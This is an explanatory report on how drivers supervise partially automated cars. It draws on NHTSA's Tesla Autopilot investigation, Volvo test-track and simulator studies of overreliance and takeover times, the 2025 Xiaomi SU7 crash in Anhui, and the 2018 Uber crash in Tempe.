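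The agency closed EA22-002 in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. It excluded about half because Autopilot was not in use, another vehicle was at fault, or there was too little information, and it sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| Car left the road in low grip, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
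| Car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes were the most serious, with 14 deaths and 49 injuries. In 59 of the crashes it examined for visibility, NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In most of the crashes it analysed, drivers did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much the system allowed, and that drivers expected the system to do more than it could.

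These figures closely match the San Antonio crash, where the driver had 12 seconds. In these crashes, drivers who were supposed to be watching often were not, even when they had plenty of time. The figures don't measure how often this happens overall, because the agency looked only at crashes. For every driver who failed to notice a parked fire engine, hundreds may have braked, and those cases leave no report. The people who judged that a hazard was visible also already knew where to look.

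The 111 cases of accidental disengagement are a different problem. On those Teslas, turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled the automatic steering but could leave the cruise control running. If the driver didn't realise this had happened, the car held its speed with nobody steering. Neither the driver nor the system was worse placed to steer, but the system had handed steering back to a driver who thought it was still automatic.

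The number of reported Tesla crashes is a poor basis for comparing Tesla with other makers. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 of the crash reports that NHTSA requires for Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. But most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically, and Ford's data collection was not designed to detect such crashes. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

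In December 2023, while EA22-002 was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to an over-the-air software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver when the automatic steering was in use, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes were all aimed at improving the driver's supervision. The recall did not require the car to detect any more than before, so the driver still had to detect whatever Autopilot missed.

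When NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has fixed the problem. It noted that updated cars had continued to crash, and that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for them to reverse. In a letter to Tesla in May 2024, it cited 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. Its testers had also compared cars before and after the update and, with the cabin camera unobstructed, found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began. By late 2025, the agency had not announced a conclusion.

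## Drivers who saw the obstacle and did not brake: a test-track experiment

The NTSB could only infer overreliance in the San Antonio crash, because crash recorders can show where a driver was looking but not what the driver expected the car to do. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied overreliance more directly in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had drivers supervise a nearly faultless car for half an hour on a Swedish test track, then put an obstacle in its path. Of the 76 drivers whose car did not respond to the obstacle, 21 (28%) hit it while looking at the road ahead.

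### The car, the drive and the obstacle

All 106 drivers in the three experiments worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automation or worked as professional test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and kept a constant gap to a second XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver. The participants knew they could override the car at any time by steering or braking.

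After 30 minutes, the cars came to either an inflatable model car or a full rubbish bag in the lane. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used video to time what each of the 76 drivers did. The obstacle first came into view about 206 metres ahead, 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The lead car then hid the obstacle again, and swerved around it when the driver was about 60 metres and 3 seconds away. Stopping from 70 km/h with hard braking takes roughly 24 metres on a dry road, so a driver who waited for the lead car to swerve still had nearly 2 seconds to start braking. The driver could also steer around the obstacle.

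In the first experiment, 30 drivers got only brief instructions. The researchers described the vehicle as a self-driving car but asked the drivers to supervise it and keep their hands off the wheel. Every driver looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least once. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed, but only one driver had started to steer before it braked.

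In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 drivers in the second experiment first read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their own responsibility for safety. The 60 drivers in the third had half an hour of training, mostly at least a day before the drive. Their trainers told them that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer themselves.

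Drivers in both experiments also got reminders to watch the road, for instance after a single glance away that lasted more than 3.4 seconds. Half of the drivers in the third experiment got another reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for 5 seconds.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
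| Training | Eyes | Model car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Model car | 5 of 15 |
| All | | | 21 of 76 |

As intended, drivers who got the reminders watched the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, they had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. But more than a quarter of them still crashed, including 9 of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel.

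The groups are too small to rank the countermeasures. In the third experiment, 30% of drivers with the hands-on-wheel rule crashed, compared with 23% of those without it. Given the usual margin of error, the rule could have done anything from cutting the crash rate by 16 percentage points to raising it by 29. The overall crash rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%. The timings are more informative, and they show no sign that holding the wheel made drivers act sooner. The median driver started steering 1.3 seconds before the obstacle with the rule and 1.6 seconds before it without.

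### What the drivers expected

After the drive, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of the 76 drivers as high-trust and 26 as low-trust, with 4 in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, making up nearly half of it.

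In another analysis of the same drivers, Pär Gustavsson and colleagues found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although they had heard or read that it might not. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Some of the drivers who crashed said they trusted the car so much because it had kept its lane and its distance well for the past half-hour.

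The drivers gave all of these answers after the event. Someone who has just driven into an obstacle in front of two researchers has an obvious reason to say that they trusted the car, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. The video timings are harder to dismiss as an excuse, but the trust ratings used to sort the drivers have the same weakness as their answers.

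| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Pipkorn and colleagues report the size of each difference between the groups as *r*, where 0 means no difference, 0.3 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.5 a large one. It was 0.08 for the first sign of surprise and 0.48 for the start of steering. The two groups therefore seem to have noticed something at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers acted later. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres during their 0.8-second delay. When the median high-trust driver began to steer, the obstacle was about 21 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time.

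Similarly, drivers showed surprise about 2 seconds earlier for the model car than for the smaller bag, but they did not start steering significantly sooner and apparently spent the extra time waiting.

None of the drivers who hit the obstacle braked, but only 6 of the 55 who avoided it did. Most of those 55 steered around it, as the lead car had just done. About half of the drivers who hit it never began to steer, and a third never put a hand on the wheel.

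### Seeing the hazard and deciding who acts

These drivers were watching the road, or at least facing it, but they failed to judge that the car would not act and that they therefore had to. This differs from the usual account of Bainbridge's pattern, in which the driver gets bored, stops watching and misses the rare emergency.

The driver of an ordinary car never has to make that judgement. A driver using Level 2 automation has to make it with very little information, and the test car did not indicate whether it had detected the obstacle. Victor and colleagues compare the situation to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

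This changes what priority inversion can mean here, because the driver could easily see the obstacle, and giving that task to a person was not obviously a mistake. But the driver's response depended on knowing whether the car had also detected the obstacle, and the driver had no good way to tell. A monitoring system that checks only gaze, as BlueCruise's does, would have detected little wrong with most of these drivers in the last few seconds.

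It is less certain that the drivers noticed the obstacle early. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it until the lead car swerved, although the researchers judged that their eyes had been on it when it first came into view. People can look straight at something without registering it. Victor and colleagues think the drivers' wrong prediction about the car is the better explanation, but they left the question open.

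The drivers who crashed had also been less attentive beforehand. In a further analysis, Emma Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road during the half-hour drive. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed showed surprise later than those who did not, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Probably, trust made drivers wait for the car to act, and those who had also noticed the obstacle late ran out of time.

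Pipkorn and colleagues suggest why the drivers waited. A driver normally brakes or steers when the image of an obstacle grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting, because some of it would be visible just before the car slowed down anyway. This explanation fits the timings, but the experiment did not test it against others.

### How far the test track resembles a road

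The largest gap in the experiments is that nobody drove the same course manually. Some people in an ordinary car would also hit a bag that appeared from behind another vehicle 3 seconds ahead, so the 28% does not measure how many crashes the automation caused.

The setting may also have made drivers more passive than they would be in traffic. They knew they were in a study, a backup driver was on board, and the obstacles were soft. Some said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. But most of them had more training than a typical buyer gets, and they had only half an hour to become complacent.

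The second experiment included an earlier failure that might have made drivers more alert. After 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it. Five of the 16 still hit the bag later. If the driver did nothing about the drift, the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have led some drivers to expect it to correct its own mistakes.

Simulator studies that compare automated with manual driving provide some of the missing evidence. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when driving manually, and came closer in time to a collision. There was no consistent difference in how soon they first looked at the hazard, which again suggests that looking at a hazard and acting on it are separate.

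*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of a malfunction in a bend, concluded that drivers are generally unsuited to spotting such a fault by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing. But Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012), in *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state*, reported that drivers responded well to incidents under high automation. Late responses are therefore not inevitable, and probably depend on the warning, the hazard and what else the driver is doing.

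### Automating steering or speed

If drivers have difficulty supervising a car that controls both steering and speed, one remedy is to leave them one of those tasks. *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) compared the two options in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The 49 participants drove the same 45-minute motorway route three times, first manually. On the second drive, 25 of them steered while adaptive cruise control managed the speed, and the other 24 controlled the speed while the car steered. On the third, the car did both for everyone.

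The drivers could read, eat, do puzzles or watch a DVD whenever they felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much of each drive the DVD was playing.

| | Cruise control group | Automatic steering group |
|---|---|---|
| First drive: manual | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Second drive: one task automated | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| Third drive: both automated | 23.1% | 43.7% |

Letting the car steer increased DVD watching about elevenfold, while letting it control the speed made almost no difference. Carsten and colleagues attribute this to the demands of each task. Steering requires a driver to look ahead almost constantly, because a small error can take the car out of its lane within seconds. Controlling speed on a clear motorway requires only an occasional check for a vehicle in front.

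The direct comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks in the table. In the second drive, the difference between the group averages was 0.48 times the spread of individual scores (Cohen's *d*), close to the 0.5 conventionally called a medium effect. But with so few drivers, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in eleven (*p* = 0.09). The rise within the automatic steering group was statistically significant, and the tiny rise in the cruise control group was not.

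The cruise control group, who still had to steer, also looked at the centre of the road less than they had in manual driving (*d* = 0.65). Everyone completed the drives in the same order, so some of this may have been boredom with a familiar route. The researchers had also told the drivers that the automation was 100% reliable, and they did not stage an emergency to test whether the drivers could respond.

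These results give some support to Homendy's habit of using adaptive cruise control without lane-centring. But drivers who have to steer can still expect the car to brake for them. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator study by Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which a vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. They were apparently waiting for the car to brake, much like the drivers on the Swedish track.

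### Automating information or decisions

Another way to divide the work is to let the machine gather and interpret information while the person decides what to do. The evidence for this comes mostly from outside driving. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) relates the problems of automated cars to a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control.

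Onnasch and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how performance changed with the degree of automation. A tau of +1 means performance always improved as automation rose, −1 means it always got worse, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and the person had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for awareness of the situation. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling further.

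They then looked at six studies comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. In a car, the first might highlight a stopped lorry on a display, while the second would decide whether to brake for it. The pattern was much stronger in these studies, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. People who still choose the actions themselves seem to stay better prepared to take over.

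Judging by the correlations listed for each study, that −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Tau measures how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so −0.90 need not mean a large drop. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on automation in complex industrial settings, doubt more generally that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

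A Level 2 car is well past this boundary, since it chooses and carries out routine actions itself. The meta-analysis gives a reason to expect that drivers will have trouble when they suddenly have to choose an action. But the operators in its experiments took over after a total breakdown, which is easier to recognise than a car's failure to react to an obstacle.

### Watching the road over weeks and months

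On the test track, reminders kept most drivers' eyes on the road for half an hour. Drivers on real roads use these systems for much longer. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared manual driving with Level 2 automation. Drivers looked at the road less and at other things more when the automation was on. The average difference was 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), a medium effect on the Cohen's *d* scale.

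The evidence that drivers take up other activities is weaker. Three simulator samples showed a large increase, averaging 0.76, but the on-road studies averaged only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that researchers were less likely to publish null results on this question, which would make the overall increase look larger than it is. They found no such signs for glances.

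One of the longer on-road studies in their review, by Noble and colleagues (2021), recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation active, the drivers looked away from the road more often and for more time in total. Their longest glance away was also longer, though their average glance was not. Rare long glances may barely change the average, but they are the most likely to coincide with a stopped car. The drivers were no more likely overall to do visual side tasks, but they were more likely to browse on their phones.

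Attention can also fade within a drive. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle (2019), drivers glanced away from the road for longer towards the end of a drive than at the start when using automation, but not when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed 10 drivers for four weeks and found that they handled their phones more with automation, but only in the later part of drives. Francesco Biondi and colleagues had 71 people drive on real roads for 160 minutes and found that their reactions to a simple signal slowed more quickly with automation. Yet in an on-road study of 30 drivers by McDonnell and colleagues (2023), reactions got quicker over time with automation. A decline is common but does not happen in every test, and drivers who respond more slowly to a signal will not necessarily miss a hazard.

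Some studies offer a little support for the idea that people become more careful as they learn a system's limits. Cooper and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive with automation for six to eight weeks and found that they did no more manual side tasks with it than without it. Mueller and colleagues (2022) found no difference in glance patterns, but they had only 20 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

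Studies that separate experienced users from novices have mostly found the opposite. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found no overall increase in side tasks with automation, but drivers with prior experience of such systems did do more of them. Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018) found that experienced users spent more time than others looking at an extra task on a screen.

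## Control handed back seconds before impact: the Xiaomi SU7 crash

Unlike the Swedish test car, which gave no sign that it had noticed the obstacle, a Xiaomi SU7 warned its driver of an obstacle on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, on the night of 29 March 2025. She took control about a second later, but the car still hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire. All three people in it died.

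The SU7 is an electric saloon from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 feature that steers, controls speed and follows the navigation route on expressways. Roadworks had closed the road ahead, so traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway.

### What the car recorded

Xiaomi published a summary of the car's data three days after the crash. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* gives the summary in English, and its times and figures match the Chinese version in 孙 and 张's *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧* (2025).

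| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Prompt to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; NOA starts to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over; wheel 22° to the left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel 1° to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |
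| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggered |

The warning therefore came 2 to 4 seconds before impact. Because the log gives only whole seconds, the true interval could be up to a second shorter or longer. Many reports gave the figure as 2 seconds. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper article, put the car about 64 metres from the obstacle at the warning. A car travels that far in 2 seconds at 116 km/h, so the distance was probably calculated from the speed.

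The brake percentages in the Chinese text give the position of the pedal, which does not show how hard the car was slowing. Carscoops instead calls them brake pressure.

All of this information comes from the manufacturer. In *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报, the industry analyst Zhang Xiang objected that a car company can choose which data to release after a crash. Xiaomi's summary omits where the driver was looking, how hard NOA braked and when the sensors first detected the barrier.

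### How much road was left

If the car slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, it averaged 29.6 metres a second. It would have covered 59 metres in 2 seconds, 89 in 3 and 118 in 4.

A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver reacts, which is speed multiplied by reaction time, plus the braking distance, *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration. At 116 km/h (32.2 m/s), a car travels 32 metres during a one-second reaction. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², takes another 65 metres, for a total of 97 metres.

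| Speed | Reaction distance (1 s) | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 km/h | 32 m | 65 m | 97 m |
| 100 km/h | 28 m | 48 m | 76 m |
| 80 km/h | 22 m | 31 m | 53 m |
| 60 km/h | 17 m | 17 m | 34 m |

Xiaomi had advertised stronger braking than this. 南方都市报 noted that the company said the car could stop from 100 km/h in 35.5 metres, an average deceleration of 10.9 m/s². At that rate, the braking distance from 116 km/h falls to 48 metres and the total stopping distance to 80 metres, still more than the car had if the warning came 2 seconds before impact.

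At 80 km/h, a driver who reacted in one second could have stopped within even the shortest of the three distances. This assumes the car would have detected the barrier from the same distance at the lower speed. If it always warned the driver 2 seconds before impact, a driver at 80 km/h would have had only 44 metres and would have hit the barrier at about 42 km/h.

The driver did not brake fully. The car lost 19 km/h in 2 to 4 seconds, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 m/s², which is at most a third of that in hard braking. Zhu Xichan, a vehicle-safety professor at Tongji University, said in *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* that the driver had pressed the pedal only about 30% and so had not slowed enough, but also that the alert came too late. The benefit of braking harder depends almost entirely on when the car hit the barrier.

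| Warning to impact | Distance | Impact speed if the driver brakes fully after 1 s | Impact speed if the car brakes fully at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | 89 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | 42 km/h | Stops in time |
| 4 s | 118 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |

These figures leave out the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force, so the actual impact speeds would be a little higher. If the interval was 2 seconds, perfect braking by the driver would have reduced the impact speed by only about 8 km/h, while immediate hard braking by the car would have reduced it by more than 60 km/h.

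The car had a separate emergency braking system, but it did not brake for this kind of object. According to the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (2025), it responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. Xiaomi said it did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. One system had therefore detected an obstacle that the other would not brake for. Restricting the system to a few types of object limits false braking, as Ford's speed cut-off did, but here it left hard braking to the driver, who could begin only after the warning or after seeing the barrier herself.

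### Look, understand, choose, act

A driver who takes over has to look at the road, understand what is there, choose a response and carry it out. An experienced driver who has been steering has usually done most of the first two steps before anything goes wrong, while a driver who has been supervising may have to do all four at once.

Looking at the road was probably the easiest step for the driver in Anhui. Understanding the situation was harder, because the message was only a warning to watch for an obstacle ahead. It did not identify the obstacle as concrete or indicate that the road now continued on the other carriageway. She then had to choose between braking in a straight line and steering for the gap. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that is braking as hard as it can has little left for turning. Braking moderately while swerving is therefore a reasonable way to attempt a diversion,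 although it is a poor way to stop.

The steering data fit such an attempt. Traffic in China drives on the right, so the opposite carriageway was to her left, and 22 degrees of steering is a firm swerve at that speed. A second later the wheel was almost straight. She may have been lining the car up with the gap or may have changed her mind; the log does not show which.

NOA had been driving for 17 minutes when it handed control back, just as the road stopped looking like an ordinary road. The driver then had only a few seconds to make the judgement that most required knowledge of the surroundings. This is the problem Bainbridge described, except that the system did detect that something was wrong and started to slow the car.

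Knowing what the automation is likely to get wrong can remove most of the delay. *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), from the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, describes a professional tester, Kang Lin, in a car driving itself at 90 km/h towards a damaged "slow" sign. Most of the lettering had fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. Kang guessed from a distance that the system would mistake it for a red traffic light and had a foot ready on the accelerator. When the car braked hard, Kang overrode it almost at once. But Kang had tested nearly every such system on the market, and few owners could have made that prediction.

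### Takeover times in experiments

Researchers have timed takeovers in hundreds of simulator drives, mostly with automation that lets the driver look away until the car signals the driver to take over. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of a blocked motorway lane. Drivers given 5 seconds began to brake or steer after about 2 seconds, and those given 7 began after about 3. The drivers with less time acted sooner but less well, braking more and checking the traffic around them less.

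In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. Their 26 participants travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator and took back control when prompted. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26.

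A meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They responded more slowly if they had been looking at another task, especially on a handheld device.

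Drivers take longer to take over in planned handovers than in emergencies because they have time to put down a book and check the mirrors before taking the wheel. An average from emergency tests is therefore a poor guide to how much warning people need, because drivers in those tests had to skip those steps and act quickly.

Touching the controls also doesn't mean that a driver is ready to use them. To test understanding separately, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road (*How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, 2017). Placement accuracy improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

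Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control of the car. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to stabilise their position in the lane. This is not a minimum safe warning time, because an unsteady driver on an empty road may be in no danger. But it does show that a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer unsteadily afterwards.

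Most of this evidence comes from simulators, but *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests* (Linda Pipkorn, Marco Dozza and Emma Tivesten, 2022) reports on 30 drivers on public roads. A hidden driver operated the car, so it appeared to drive itself. When they received a request to take over, participants tended to look at the instrument display before the road. Their attention to the road took more than 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving. A warning that drivers have to read can therefore delay their looking at the road.

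The driver in Anhui responded in roughly a second, compared with the meta-analysis's average of 2.7 seconds, so a study that measured only takeover time would have counted her response as good. At 116 km/h, a driver with the average response time would travel 87 metres before responding and need about 152 metres in total to stop.

### The view that the warning was an extra

Many engineers think a Level 2 car should not be judged by how much warning it gives. Zhang Kangkang, an automotive specialist with a doctorate from Tsinghua University, told 南方都市报 that takeover time is a Level 3 concept, used to help determine when responsibility passes to the person. At Level 2 the driver is always responsible, so a late warning cannot transfer responsibility. Zhang thought a driver who was not speeding and took over promptly should have been able to follow the diversion, though 2 seconds might not have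 been enough.

The owner's manual supports this reading, since it lists construction vehicles, cones, guardrails and diversion signs among the hazards the driver must be ready to brake for. A vehicle-safety academic told 中国新闻周刊 that expressway roadworks are announced in advance on LED boards, whose text no car could read at the time. If there was such a board before this closure, the driver had access to better information than the car, and much earlier.

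Xiaomi's timeline does not show whether the driver was watching the road. The last attention alert came more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle warning, or almost 15 kilometres at the recorded speed. The system may have issued no further alerts because she was attentive, or because it missed her inattention, as BlueCruise's did. Her takeover within a second suggests that she was not absorbed in something else, but a startled driver can also brake quickly.

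Xiaomi's summary does not give the distance from which she could have seen the closure, whereas the NTSB measured the sight lines in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A driver who noticed the barrier without help and took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 113 metres to stop from 116 km/h. Noticing the closure from that far away on an unlit road might have been difficult if the barrier was the first sign of the roadworks, but easy if cones and flashing lights led up to it.

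Zhang Kangkang's argument is sound as an account of who was responsible, but it is weaker as a defence of the design, because a driver who saw the roadworks still could not have known whether the car would deal with them. 南方都市报 pointed out that Xiaomi had advertised NOA as able to avoid roadworks. Although the manual told drivers to take over, one who believed the advertising and saw cones ahead had a reason to let the car continue, much like the Swedish drivers who waited for their cars to steer around the bag.

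Speed also mattered a great deal, as the stopping distances show. Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* quotes the driver's mother as saying that her daughter had held a licence since July 2022 and had driven this car alone from Wuhan to Foshan several times. Zhu Xichan suggested barring drivers from NOA after repeated alerts for distraction. But the log shows only one such alert and one prompt to hold the wheel, eight and a half minutes apart, so such a rule might not have applied to this driver.

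### The recall and the redesigned car

Authorities in Tongling, where the crash happened, set up a special team to investigate. Police had announced no findings by 7 April 2025, according to 上观新闻. 虎嗅网's *小米SU7* (2026), a long retrospective on the car from July 2026, discusses the crash but cites no official conclusion about its cause. The crash is easy to confuse with a later fatal one in Chengdu in October 2025, in which an SU7 crashed at 167 km/h and police suspected the driver of being drunk (Caixin, 2026).

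The closest thing to an official judgement is Xiaomi's September 2025 recall of 116,887 standard SU7s, the version in the Anhui crash, for a software update. According to the summary of the recall notice in 界面新闻's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*, the highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle rare extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene. Insurance Journal's *China's EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) linked the crash to draft safety rules for Level 2 cars that China published the same week as the recall.

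Under the recall, inadequate warning counts as a safety problem even in a car whose driver is supposed to be watching anyway. This is evidence against treating the warning as a mere extra, though it does not establish what happened in Anhui.

Xiaomi also made lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not depend on daylight, standard on the new SU7 launched in March 2026. Previously, only the more expensive versions had it. Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026) describes this and several other changes as a response to public worry about assisted driving and door locks. Lidar might have detected the concrete sooner, but the benefit would have depended on whether the car or the driver braked. If the car had detected the barrier 100 metres away and immediately braked hard, it would have stopped with about 35 metres to spare. If it had only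 sounded a warning, a driver who took the average 2.7 seconds to respond would still have hit the barrier at more than 100 km/h.

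## Emergency braking withheld from the machine: the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, where nobody has to watch the road. During testing, a paid safety driver sat at the wheel and supervised.

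The work was therefore divided during testing much as it is at Level 2. The crash is also an unusually clear case of blocking, because Uber's software detected that a collision was imminent and, by design, did not brake hard. In Anhui, by contrast, the Xiaomi's emergency braking did not respond to barriers.

### What the software detected

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was in the right-hand through lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The timeline comes from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

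| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
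| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and from what objects of that type usually do. But each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually predicted that a newly classified object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It therefore repeatedly discarded the best evidence that Herzberg was heading into the car's path, which was her movement across the road.

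The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it tracked that person and consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, although it trained its safety drivers to watch for them and the drivers routinely encountered them.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

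### The one-second wait

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of its full braking ability, or to increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the second began. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision when the second ended, the car braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

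An obstacle that already requires braking beyond the limit will require even harder braking a second later unless it moves or the car finds a way around it. The rule therefore perversely let the car brake firmly after the wait only if the danger had eased; otherwise, the car slowed gently.

In Tempe, the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

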